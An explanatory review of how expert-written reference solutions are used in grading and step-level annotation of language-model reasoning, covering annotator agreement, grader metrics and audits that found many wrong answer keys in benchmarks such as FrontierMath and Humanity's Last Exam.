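# Expert-written reference solutions in the evaluation and annotation of model reasoning

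## Reference answers, reference solutions and marking schemes

Researchers test how well language models (the programs behind chatbots) can reason by giving them problems in mathematics, physics and other fields. A benchmark is a fixed collection of such problems with rules for scoring. Every benchmark of this kind includes some record of what counts as correct, and for many of the harder benchmarks this includes full solutions written by experts. People use these solutions to look for errors in a model's reasoning and to check official answers they suspect are wrong. Automated graders often receive them too. A written solution can save hours of expert work, but it can also mislead, because most problems can be solved in more than one way and experts make mistakes.

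The reference answer is the final result recorded as correct, such as a number or a formula. The reference solution is a derivation or proof, written or approved by an expert, that leads to the reference answer. A marking scheme lists what earns or loses points on one problem, and its author often starts from a reference solution. The response is the model's own attempt, which is the text being judged.

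An annotator is a person who scores responses or assigns step labels. A step label marks one step of a response as correct or incorrect, and some datasets label only the first wrong step. An automated grader, or LLM judge, is a language model that does the same work. Reference-free grading uses only the problem and the response, without a reference answer or solution.

### One sum and two responses

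For the sum 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 99, the reference answer is 2,500. The reference solution pairs the first term with the last (1 + 99), the second with the second-last (3 + 97), and so on to 49 + 51. The 50 terms form 25 pairs, each adding up to 100.

One response proves by induction, without mentioning pairs, that the first n odd numbers sum to n². The claim holds for n = 1, since 1 = 1². If the first k odd numbers sum to k², then adding the next one, 2k + 1, gives k² + 2k + 1, which is (k + 1)². Since 99 is the fiftieth odd number, the sum is 50², or 2,500.

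Another response calculates the first four sums as 1, 4, 9 and 16, sees that they are squares, and concludes that the fiftieth must be 50². This is correct, but the response doesn't prove that the pattern continues beyond the fourth sum.

Both responses pass an answer check, because both end in 2,500. Checking the steps separates them, since every line of the induction holds but the small-case argument fails at the jump from four cases to fifty. Annotators still need a rule for this check, because the problem says "find" rather than "prove" and a lenient annotator might accept the jump. Mao, Kim and Zhou (2024), in *CHAMP*, a set of 270 competition problems, define the first wrong step as an objective mistake, such as an arithmetic error or a misreading of the question. An implausible-looking strategy does not count. Under that rule the induction has no wrong step, even if it looks odd beside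 the pairing.

A grader who has just read the reference solution expects 25 pairs and, finding none, may mark the induction down for leaving out the main idea. But the induction is an alternative method, meaning a valid approach that the reference solution does not use. Marking it down would be deference, which means following the reference where an independent check would give a different verdict. The reference solution is far more useful when a response does pair the terms but counts 24 pairs and arrives at 2,400, because the grader can compare the two and see the error at once.

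A marking scheme can build in the same bias. Suppose a seven-point scheme based on the pairing gives two points for counting the terms, three for forming the pairs and two for the multiplication. A grader who applied it literally would give the induction two points. Chen (2025), in *Guidance for problem captains*, a guide for graders at the US Ersatz Math Olympiad, recommends a separate list for each class of approach. Graders then take the highest score that any one list gives and never add items across lists. Chen also warns that a scheme is meant to settle only the normal papers, and that strange ones should go to the person in charge of that problem. In a sample scheme for a number theory problem, a correct answer alone earns 0 points, as does a proof that covers only special cases. By that standard, the small-case response would get little or nothing.

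Contest problems that ask for a proof often have no final answer to compare. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad with its reference solution and marking scheme. The task is to prove that a certain polynomial has a non-real root. The reference solution reduces the problem to a simpler case, uses a counting argument to show that two related polynomials lack the same term, deduces that a third polynomial lacks two consecutive terms, and proves that a polynomial with such a gap cannot have only distinct real roots. The marking scheme awards 1, 2, 2 and 2 points for these stages. The reference solution gives two proofs of the last stage, either of which earns full marks. A proof that avoided the counting argument would match fewer items in the marking scheme, however good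 it was.

### What the datasets store

Two of the datasets that shaped this field include worked solutions, but these were not used for grading. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced 12,500 competition problems, each with a step-by-step solution and a final answer in a marked box. Scoring compares only the boxed answers, treating 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. The solutions were mainly used to teach models. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems with solutions in everyday language. Cobbe and colleagues also trained a model to judge responses. They labelled its training examples only by whether the final answer was right, and acknowledged that this lets some flawed reasoning through.

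Later benchmarks keep fuller records. Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, describe 57 physics problems that range from undergraduate exercises to steps in research papers. Each record contains:

- the problem statement and the full solution;
- the names of the people who contributed them, and of the reviewers;
- an identification number and a version number;
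- the field of physics, a difficulty level from 1 to 5 and the date of entry;
- for harder problems, a note on how closely published work already contains the solution.

A problem may turn out to contain an error or an ambiguity, so the version number lets a reader check whether an old score refers to the corrected problem. The reviewers' names show that somebody besides the author was responsible for looking at the solution, but not how closely they looked.

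The reference answer in TPBench is, unusually, a short computer program, and models must give their final answers in the same form. Chung and colleagues chose this form because the same formula can be written in many ways, and they found language models unreliable at recognising that two expressions are equal. For a photon that bounces off an electron, for example, the program takes the photon's energy, the angle and a few physical constants, and returns the new frequency. A checker runs the expert's program and the model's on the same inputs and compares the numbers. This shows only whether the two formulas agree on those inputs, so a response with two mistakes that cancel each other would pass. The team therefore also had a language model compare each response with the expert solution and grade it from A to D, with partial credit for sound steps.

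### Three uses of a reference solution

The oldest use of reference solutions is checking the answer key, the full list of reference answers. A checker who has only the final answer must solve the problem again, and if the results differ, someone still has to find out which is wrong. For GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues had other workers re-solve every problem, then repaired or discarded those where the answers disagreed. In a second round on a smaller subset, answers still disagreed on 1.7% of problems. Re-solving takes little work for grade-school arithmetic but a lot for research-level physics. A checker who also has a derivation can instead go through it line by line and identify the line that fails.

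Readers may miss a false step in a fluent derivation. The same author also tends to write both the solution and the answer, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is correct. Published solutions aren't always usable either. Mao and colleagues took their problems from a well-known book on problem solving, but had to verify and write out every solution themselves because the solution manual often skipped steps and occasionally contained typographical errors.

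Reference solutions are meant to save annotators time. Chung and colleagues observe that with long chains of reasoning, human experts often have to work through the solution in detail themselves before they can spot an error. A reference solution may spare them that work, but the work is also what makes their verdict independent, so annotators who skip it risk deferring to the reference. Several projects have tried to prevent this through their instructions. *QEDBENCH* (2026) explicitly told the 48 experts grading its university-level proofs to give full credit to any logically complete proof, including one that takes a different path from the reference. Ma and colleagues told their annotators to use the marking scheme as a detailed guide to the expected solution and not as a rigid checklist. The organisers evidently anticipated the problem, but the instructions alone don't establish whether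 graders followed them.

The newest use of reference solutions is in automated grading. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, built a grader for olympiad proofs by giving the model Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, the response, a reference solution and grading guidelines. The hope is that a model that could not solve the problem can still compare a response with a correct solution and tell how far an unfinished attempt has got. Luong and colleagues report that their grader is sometimes too harsh on unconventional but correct proofs. Such a grader might also give too much credit to a response that merely resembles the reference.

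### Measuring agreement with experts

Most studies judge a grader by comparing its scores with experts' scores on the same responses. Three measures are common, and a grader can do well on one and badly on another.

For n responses with grader scores g and expert scores e, mean absolute error, (1/n) Σ |g − e|, is the average distance between the two scores. Signed error, (1/n) Σ (g − e), is the average of grader score minus expert score, so it is positive when the grader is too generous on average and negative when it is too harsh.

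Rank agreement is how closely a grader's ranking of responses by quality matches the experts' ranking, regardless of the absolute scores. To calculate Kendall's tau, a common measure of it, one subtracts the number of response pairs that the grader and experts put in opposite orders from the number they put in the same order, then divides by the total number of pairs. The result ranges from −1, a complete reversal, to 1, a perfect match.

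Here are invented scores for five responses, on the olympiad scale from 0 to 7:

| | Experts | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Response 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Response 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Response 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Response 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Mean absolute error | | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Signed error | | −1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Kendall's tau | | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

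Grader A scores every response one point too low but ranks them perfectly, so adding a point to each score would remove the error. Grader B has the smallest mean absolute error, and its signed error is zero because two scores that are too high cancel two that are too low. But it puts two of the ten pairs in the wrong order, which gives a Kendall's tau of (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Grader C also ranks the responses perfectly, but it scores only the three weakest too high. Subtracting a point from every score would bring its signed error to zero but leave a mean absolute error of 0.8.

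The best grader depends on what the scores are for. A and C both identify the strongest of the five responses, but B would pick the wrong one. B is the best choice for a benchmark's average score because it matches the experts' average of 4, while A gives 3 and C gives 5. With a pass mark of 6, the experts, B and C each pass two responses, and A passes only one.

In *Against exploitable rubrics*, Chen, blogging as vEnhance (2024), makes a related point about human contests. The exact scores matter, not just the order in which they rank the papers, because contests add scores across problems and contestants learn from past schemes what earns points. Some then work through special cases with no intention of solving the problem, much like the small-case response above.

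Measured agreement also depends on which responses go into the calculation. Ma and colleagues compute rank agreement separately for each problem, using a version of Kendall's tau that corrects for ties. A grader therefore gets no credit for merely giving lower grades on harder problems. The measure is coarse, however, because three responses to a problem form only three pairs, and without ties tau can then take only four values. Luong and colleagues compare a model's average grade over 30 problems with the experts' average for the same model. They caution that averaging smooths out errors on individual responses, so a grader can rank models roughly correctly and still be unreliable on a single proof.

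## What annotation projects report about labour and agreement

Comparing a grader with experts requires experts to judge some responses first. Labelling individual steps takes them a lot of time, and the teams that collect these labels usually report whom they hired, what the annotators were shown and how often they agreed. These reports are the main evidence on whether reference solutions save human labour. But the teams were building datasets, not running experiments on annotators, so their reports describe the work better than they explain what made it faster.

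### From a response to a step label

Before annotators can judge a response step by step, someone has to divide it into steps. Some models put a blank line after every short remark and others pack several deductions into one paragraph, so annotators can't apply one standard to both. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked a language model to move the breaks without changing the wording. The model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of responses, and the team removed any whose final answer had changed.

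The annotator then reads the steps in order and looks for the first wrong one. Many projects stop there because later steps are hard to judge. A later step may follow the rules of algebra but use a wrong number from an earlier one. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) labels every step and counts any step that rests on an earlier mistake as wrong. In its example, a response gives 1 + 1 = 3, then adds 5 to get 8. Both steps count as wrong, although 3 + 5 does equal 8. Newer models often flag their own mistakes, so *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) counts a later step as correct if it repairs the mistake or starts again on a sound approach.

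Teams can use the reference at three points in this process. They often use the reference answer to pick a balanced mix of responses with right and wrong final answers. They may show annotators the reference answer, the reference solution or both. Some also check the finished labels against the reference answer, as Zheng and colleagues did when they dropped the few responses that annotators had passed despite a wrong final answer. What annotators see while they label affects their labour most directly, and early teams made different choices about what to show them.

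### What the early projects showed their annotators

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind asked annotators to find the first major mistake in responses to grade-school problems from GSM8K. Each annotator saw the problem, the reference solution and the response. The paper defines a major mistake as a step that contains incorrect information or that has to be undone before the correct solution can be reached, so an alternative method does not count as a mistake.

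Uesato and colleagues had trouble finding reliable annotators even for grade-school arithmetic. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed a test that required them to label at least three of four responses correctly. The team later removed the work of four of those 21 because they agreed with other annotators on fewer than 75% of the responses that two people had labelled. The remaining annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time. The team acknowledges that this figure is slightly inflated, because they had used the same responses to decide whom to remove.

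Even with a reference solution, agreement was much weaker on responses with a correct final answer, where annotators had to decide whether all the reasoning was sound. They gave the same verdict 87% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement, since annotators passed most of these responses. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a wrong final answer usually comes with a fairly clear mistake, while flaws behind a right answer are subtler.

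The same project offers some evidence that human annotators may defer to the reference solution. At first the team also asked them to rewrite the wrong step, but some rewrites followed the reference solution too closely even when the earlier steps of the response took a different, valid approach. The team dropped the rewrites partly for this reason. It doesn't report how many had this problem, and says it checked this and several other observations less carefully than its main results. Correcting a step is also a different task from labelling one, so the rewrites don't show that the labels were biased.

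Other teams used much the same set-up. For *GRACE* (2023), a method of steering a model towards correct reasoning steps, two annotators with reference solutions labelled 100 responses and reached a kappa of 0.93. Given this agreement, the team had only one of them label all 400. The annotators for *AutoPRM* (2024) also read a standard solution beside each response, for both commonsense and mathematics questions.

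For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI built PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 responses to problems from MATH. They withheld MATH's worked solutions from annotators "to avoid biasing them towards one particular path", but supplied the reference answers, which can help annotators notice that they have misunderstood a problem. The researchers labelled some responses themselves and admitted only annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. They mixed further test questions into the later work and removed annotators whose quality fell too far.

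Comparing this 75% with the 92% at DeepMind would not show the effect of reference solutions, because the 75% was an entry requirement and the 92% was a result. The problems also differed in difficulty, and the OpenAI annotators had to mark down unreasonable steps as well as incorrect ones.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MR-GSM8K*, gave annotators reference solutions but told them not to trust these fully. Their dataset covers about 3,000 responses to GSM8K problems and variants. According to the annotation manual, for some problems "the solution process in this reference answer may be incorrect", although the final answer is right. Annotators still had to read the reference carefully, make sure they understood the problem before judging, and report any problem that seemed faulty. Without this warning, an annotator who saw a response disagree with the reference would naturally assume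 the response was wrong.

The manual also instructs annotators to explain each error in writing and give the correct reasoning, which makes a mistaken label easier to challenge. Two people labelled each response and a supervisor reviewed their disagreements. Half of the labels then went through another check, and the authors inspected about 10% themselves.

### Reference solutions for doctoral-level annotators

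ProcessBench, which the Qwen team at Alibaba published in December 2024, gives the clearest account of why annotators might need reference solutions. It contains 3,400 responses by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections that reach olympiad level, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to pass an examination and complete a tutorial.

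The annotators only had to find the first error in each response, not solve the problems, but they told the team that they became quite hesitant when unsure of the correct approach. They said this affected both their speed and the quality of their labels. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them the reference solutions and answers from the original datasets and explicitly told them to keep verifying each response step by step.

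Annotators who only check steps still need to know how to solve the problem, because the team also counted a missing condition or justification as an error if it affected the validity of the response. To decide whether a gap is serious, an annotator needs some idea of what a complete argument requires, and a reference solution provides one such argument. A reference solution is less useful when a response takes another route, because the response's gaps may concern facts that the reference solution does not use.

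Three annotators labelled each response. If they did not all agree, the team added a fourth and, if needed, a fifth, until three had given the same label. It discarded responses that never reached three matching labels, for instance when five annotators split two, two and one. About 30% of responses were lost in the whole process. The table shows how often the first three annotators agreed on the remaining responses, and how often a correct final answer had faulty reasoning behind it.

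| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three agreed, where the final label was an error | 66.7% | 59.4% | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| First three agreed, where the final label was "all correct" | 95.9% | 91.9% | 85.0% | 80.1% |
| Faulty reasoning among responses with correct final answers | 3.5% | 18.8% | 32.2% | 51.8% |

Agreement falls as the problems get harder. It is also always lower for faulty responses than for correct ones, partly because annotators must choose the same step as well as agree that something is wrong. On Omni-MATH, the first three annotators agreed on fewer than half of the faulty responses.

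Agreement across all the labelled responses was even lower than the table shows, because the table leaves out the discarded ones. Across the four collections, the first three annotators agreed on about 66% of the responses that the team kept, but only roughly 46% when the discarded 30% are included. If nearly every discarded response went to five people, the rule meant that the 3,400 published labels took around 19,000 individual judgements, about 7,000 of them on discarded responses. Reference solutions may have made each judgement easier, but annotators still often disagreed.

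The last row of the table shows the value of this work. The team kept 500 responses to Omni-MATH problems that had correct final answers, and its annotators found errors in the reasoning of 259 of them. An answer check would have passed all 500. The rate partly reflects the strict standard on missing justifications, and the responses came from open models from 2024 or earlier. Having a complete official solution to hand might also have made annotators stricter about gaps, but the published figures can't settle this because they include no labels by annotators who worked without one.

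### The hours behind 200 olympiad responses

Pandit and colleagues at Salesforce published Hard2Verify in October 2025, and their report is unusual in saying how long annotation took. They took 80 problems from recent olympiads, most requiring a proof or other open-ended answer, and collected 200 responses from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, totalling 1,860 steps.

The 52 annotators came through Turing, a company that supplies experts for such work, and 35 of them had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. They received the official solutions and could consult the internet, mathematical software and language models. The guidelines describe the reference solution as "an example of a valid approach" that may not be the only one.

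After the first grading, each response went through three rounds of review. Grading took 90 minutes per response on average and reviewing took 63, with the longest response taking up to four hours. Pandit and colleagues put the total at over 500 hours. The sums work out only if the 63 minutes cover all three rounds together:

- grading: 200 × 90 minutes = 300 hours;
- reviewing: 200 × 63 minutes = 210 hours;
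- total: 510 hours.

If each of the three rounds had taken 63 minutes, the total would have been 930 hours. Under the interpretation that fits, each response took about two and a half hours of expert time, or about 16 minutes per step. This excludes the pilot study and the Salesforce team's spot-checks.

The guidelines help explain why the official solutions did not make this quick. Whenever a response uses a theorem, the annotator must verify that the theorem's conditions hold and that the response applies it properly. If a response covers a second case with "by a similar argument", the annotator must check that a similar argument works. In one response to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, the annotators found that the analysis omitted one case and used a theorem without specifying the estimate it relied on. To find faults like these, an annotator has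 to work through the response's own argument, whatever approach the official solution takes.

They do not report how often annotators agreed. Zheng and colleagues report agreement but not how long the annotation took. So neither project shows how many hours it takes to produce a label that several experts reach independently.

### Step labels in 2026

Experts often disagree about where a response to a hard problem goes wrong. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 responses by three frontier models to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions. In a pilot, six annotators independently labelled 18 responses. Pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a response contained an error, but only 43.4% of the time on the exact step. Counting neighbouring steps as a match raised the second figure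 to 64.3%.

The largest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an approach and then abandons it. Yeadon and colleagues decided to count false claims as errors even during exploration, but not sound attempts that lead nowhere. A reference solution could not have resolved the disagreement, because it was about what to call an error, not about the physics.

In the main study, physicists labelled only 174 of the 237 responses because the team lacked the resources for more. According to the final labels, which also drew on a separate review by language models, 24 of the 154 responses with a correct final answer (about 16%) contained an error. This is far below the 51.8% for Omni-MATH, but Yeadon and colleagues used much newer models and a different subject, and did not count a plausible claim as an error merely because its justification was incomplete.

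Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, tried to reduce disagreement through discussion. Three annotators labelled each response to the science and logic problems, and could skip any that exceeded their knowledge. When they disagreed, they read each other's labels and reasons, then either changed their minds or wrote a rebuttal. After two rounds, the team discarded the responses that still had no majority, along with a few others. This removed about 15% in all, half the rate in ProcessBench. But ProcessBench required three matching labels, whereas *LSR-Ben* required only two and let annotators persuade each other.

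Other recent teams cut human labour by having machines label the steps first. For *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, two models from different companies label every step, and the kind of human review that follows depends on whether they agree. Yang and colleagues had already used people mainly as checkers in 2025. Their annotators saw the reference answer and a model's label and reason for each step, and judged whether both label and reason were acceptable. They accepted 96.3% of the labels from OpenAI's o1 and 66.8% of those from GPT-4o. Checking is probably faster than labelling from scratch, but annotators who read a model's reason first may defer to it, just as they may defer to a reference solution. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses no human step labels and relies instead on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

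### An unmeasured saving

The projects differ widely in what they gave annotators besides the problem and the response:

| Project | Material supplied |
|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Reference solution |
| Lightman and colleagues | Reference answer only |
| Zeng and colleagues | Reference solution, with a warning that it may be wrong |
| Zheng and colleagues | Reference solution and answer, added after annotators reported difficulty |
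| Pandit and colleagues | Official solution, described as one valid approach |
| Yang and colleagues | Reference answer, with a model's label and reason for each step |

None of these projects compared annotators who had reference solutions with annotators who did not. The claim that solutions make annotation easier rests mainly on feedback from the ProcessBench annotators. Their account of their own hesitation is credible, but it describes the work before they received solutions. The solutions plausibly helped, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how much faster the work went afterwards, or whether the labels improved.

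Comparing projects can't fill this gap, because they differ in their problems, annotators, definitions of an error and rules for discarding responses. Higher agreement would not settle the question either. Two annotators with the same reference solution might agree more often because they both understand the problem better or because they both marked down the same alternative method.

A direct test would assign the same responses at random to annotators with and without the reference solution, and record how long each annotator took. Experts who had solved the problems without seeing the reference would then decide which labels were right. The test should include many responses that use a different method from the reference, since those are where it is most likely to mislead annotators. Pandit and colleagues report that a first grading takes 90 minutes. At that rate, labelling 100 olympiad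 responses once under each condition would take 300 hours, and probably more, since annotators without the solution would likely work more slowly.

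## Audits of benchmarks that have written solutions

The annotation projects mostly treated the reference solutions as correct, although Zeng and colleagues warned their annotators that some might be wrong. When a reference answer is wrong, a correct response fails the answer check. Several teams have recently audited hard benchmarks for such errors, and their results give some idea of whether writing out a solution makes the reference answer more accurate.

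Authors who write out every step of a solution may notice a mistake before they submit the question. Other people can later use the solution to find mistakes that the author missed. A project can have one of these benefits without the other. For example, a group of mathematicians in Leipzig asked for solutions only to help authors catch their own mistakes.

### Solutions written only for their authors

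Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, describe 100 research-level questions that 49 mathematicians wrote between 1 April and 15 May 2026, mostly during a three-day workshop at a Max Planck Institute. Each question needed a single, well-defined answer, such as a number or a polynomial, that nobody could realistically guess. Contributors could draw on published research but not on unpublished proofs. They submitted each question in three stages:

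1. The contributor entered the question and its answer.
2. Five language models attempted the question without seeing the answer, and automated graders compared their answers with the contributor's. The question went forward only if at most three of the five models had answered correctly.
3. The contributor entered a worked solution leading to the answer from the first stage, together with references.

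The solutions were not used in scoring, and neither the models nor the other contributors saw them. The organisers wanted them only because writing a solution forces the author to think through the derivation. In several cases, the contributor found a mistake in the original construction while writing the solution and corrected the answer.

Stump and colleagues don't count these cases, and writing may not fully explain them. By the third stage, contributors had already read the models' replies, and many had revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, in response. An author who has seen several models agree on a different answer has good reason to check their own more carefully while writing.

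The second stage also made errors more common among the questions that remained. A model that correctly solves a question with a wrong reference answer is marked as having failed, so any benchmark that keeps only the questions models fail will keep nearly all the faulty ones. Suppose contributors draft 100 questions, ten of them with wrong reference answers, and models correctly answer half of the 90 sound ones. Removing those leaves 45 sound questions and ten faulty ones, which raises the share of faulty questions from 10% to 18%.

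The organisers then audited the whole collection. Contributors could see everyone's questions beside the models' answers and solutions, and their discussions led to some major corrections. A language model reviewed every submission for inconsistencies, missing content and errors of reasoning, and flagged 16 potential mathematical problems. The organisers wrote to the authors concerned, who revised 12 question statements, mostly in minor ways, and the organisers removed three questions. Finally, authors rechecked the questions that no model had solved after three rounds of testing.

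Four more answers were found to be wrong during testing. The authors changed three of them to the answers GPT-5.5 Pro had given. For the fourth, the author reached an answer different from both the original and the model's. When a model disagrees with the answer key, the author has reason to rework the problem but shouldn't simply adopt the model's answer.

Together with the three removed questions, these four answers bring the total to seven serious faults in presumably 103 questions, or about 7%. Writing a solution had not exposed any of the seven. Few wrong answers probably remain, because by September 2026 models had produced the recorded answer to 99 of the 100 questions at least once, and two parties who independently reach the same long polynomial are unlikely to both be wrong. This evidence is weaker for the three answers that authors had changed to match a model's, and for several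 questions that turned out to have only a few possible answers.

### The FrontierMath review

FrontierMath is a much larger set of difficult mathematics problems, built by the research institute Epoch AI. Its problem writers also had to supply solutions. Epoch AI's *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, an advertisement for these writers, asked for people with a doctoral-level background to write problems and review one another's, in order to keep errors rare in both "question statements and solutions". Writers had to provide solutions in Python where a problem needed programming. The advertisement sets no standard for how fully they had to explain the mathematics.

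Epoch AI initially believed that errors in FrontierMath were rare. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it reported that it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be safe. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and began a full human review.

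The human review found even more errors. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the version released on 12 June corrected 123 problems and removed five in the three lower tiers, and corrected 12 and removed seven in the hardest tier. In total, 147 of the 350 problems (42%) were corrected or removed. The rate was about 43% in the lower tiers and 38% in the hardest one, so the hardest problems were no more error-prone than the rest.

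Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". Every model scored higher on the corrected version, but the ranking of models stayed similar. The old version was therefore still usable for ranking models by mathematical ability, although it badly understated how many problems each could solve.

Epoch AI hasn't broken the errors down by type, so it is hard to know why authors and reviewers missed so many. One plausible reason is that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so reviewers may have read their colleagues' solutions without solving the problems themselves. By 2026, models could attempt every problem many times, and reviewers used the models' answers to find places worth checking.

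Some errors lie outside the solution. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a mistake in the statement of one public problem, which several models had answered correctly as misstated. If the author's solution addressed the intended problem, every line of it could have been correct, and a reviewer would have noticed the mistake only by comparing the solution with the exact wording of the problem.

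### Humanity's Last Exam

Most audits of this kind concern Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 questions on many subjects. Many of the questions come with a rationale, HLE's term for a reference solution. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the problem, rationale and answer separately. Outside experts judged each part, and the team had several models attempt each question eight times to see whether they could reproduce the answer. The team's own reviewers then made the final decision.

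The reviewers approved 668 questions, or 27% of the benchmark, without changes. For questions that looked faulty but repairable, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections to the problem first, then the solution, then the answer, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed unresolved, for example because experts disagreed or nobody available had the necessary knowledge. The 73% that were revised or unresolved did not necessarily have wrong answers, since a revision might concern only the wording of a question and some unresolved questions may be sound.

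Zhai and colleagues sort errors into 19 categories:

- Five concern the problem, such as an ambiguous statement, a false premise or missing information.
- Ten concern the rationale. They include an omitted condition and a rule applied where it doesn't hold, but also unnecessary steps, which do no harm to the answer.
- Four concern the answer, which may contradict a correct solution, give only part of what the question asks for, be too vague to check, or contain garbled notation.

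In this audit, the rationale mainly helped reviewers find errors. If the rationale leads to a different result from the recorded answer, at least one of them is wrong, and a reviewer can notice the mismatch before solving the problem. The check fails when both contain the same mistake.

Correcting the benchmark raised the scores of eight models by 7 to 10 percentage points on average. On questions where the original problem or answer was wrong, the average gain was 30 to 40 points.

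Other audits of HLE have covered different subjects and used stricter or looser definitions of a fault. Yeadon and colleagues, whose step labels the previous section described, closely reviewed 99 physics questions while preparing their dataset and found 16 reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. They also dropped questions with more than one defensible answer. In one about metal fatigue, the reference answer assumed a maximum of ten million load cycles, but one million is an equally standard choice and gives a different result. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which found that about 30% of HLE's chemistry and biology answers are probably wrong.

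### A wrong answer at the end of a correct derivation

Ansari and colleagues, mostly at Yale University, did their own audit of six physics benchmarks, including HLE's physics questions. In one HLE question, an observer sees four distant stars with the same angle between every pair. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees a right angle between stars 1 and 2, and 135° between star 3 and each of them. The question asks for the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄) for the second observer, where θᵢⱼ is the angle between stars i and j.

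Motion changes both the angles between the stars and the frequency of their light. But for any two stars i and j, special relativity gives all observers the same value of fᵢfⱼ(1 − cos θᵢⱼ), where fᵢ and fⱼ are the frequencies an observer measures. Now consider the ratio

(1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃) / [(1 − cos θ₃₄)(1 − cos θ₁₂)].

Each star appears once above the line and once below it, so the frequencies cancel and both observers must get the same value. For the first observer all the angles are equal, which makes the ratio 1. For the second observer it follows that

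(1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄) = (1 − cos 90°)/(1 − cos 135°) = 1/(1 + √2/2) = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59.

GPT-5.6-Sol, the model under test, gave this answer. The benchmark's answer was −√2, which is impossible because 1 − cos θ is never negative. The physicist who reviewed the case noted that the reference solution had the correct algebraic expression and went wrong only in the final arithmetic.

The author apparently wrote out the whole approach but missed a mistake in the last line. The written expression still made the reviewer's work easier, because it showed that the physics was sound and only the final simplification needed correcting.

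### From 51% to 93%

HLE's physics section has 202 questions without images. To find cases worth auditing, Ansari and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each question and stopped as soon as the original grader accepted an answer. The grader accepted an answer to 104 questions and rejected every attempt at the other 98. Physicists reviewed one rejected response for each of these and decided what had gone wrong:

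- 86 were benchmark errors, meaning that the problem or the reference answer was at fault;
- 4 were grader errors, where the response matched a correct reference answer but the grader rejected it;
- 8 were model errors.

The model scored 104/202 (51.5%) in this run before any correction. Accepting the four responses that the grader had wrongly rejected raises the score to 108/202 (53.5%), and removing the 86 faulty questions raises it to 108/116 (93.1%). Almost all of the increase therefore depends on the reviewers' judgement that those 86 questions were faulty.

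That judgement was often difficult. Two reviewers independently examined 84 of the 98 cases and chose the same cause in 60 (71%). In 11 of the 24 disagreements, one reviewer blamed the benchmark and the other the grader, so both thought the model was not at fault. The other 13 disagreements were about whether the model had made the error, and they outnumber the eight model errors in the final count. A third review settled each disagreement. The reviewers could see an AI-written preliminary assessment, which may have influenced their verdicts.

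The 93% is also a generous measure of the model's ability, because a question counted as solved if any of up to five attempts was accepted. Ansari and colleagues base their main result on separate runs, averaging four attempts per question. The average score rises from 47.3% on the original questions to 78.7% on the 116 that remained. About a fifth of the individual attempts at those 116 questions still failed, so the model made mistakes considerably more often than the eight model errors suggest.

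An audit of rejected responses misses faults in questions where the grader accepted the answer. A model may make the same mistake as the question's author, guess which of two conventions the author intended, or pick the recorded option in a multiple-choice question for a bad reason. In each case the response passes, so nobody checks the question. The count of 86 faulty questions, about 43% of the 202, is therefore a minimum.

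Such hidden faults could also lower the corrected score. Suppose ten of the 104 accepted answers were wrong but matched wrong reference answers. If experts corrected those references and kept the questions, the score in the audit run would fall from 108/116 to 98/116, or 84.5%.

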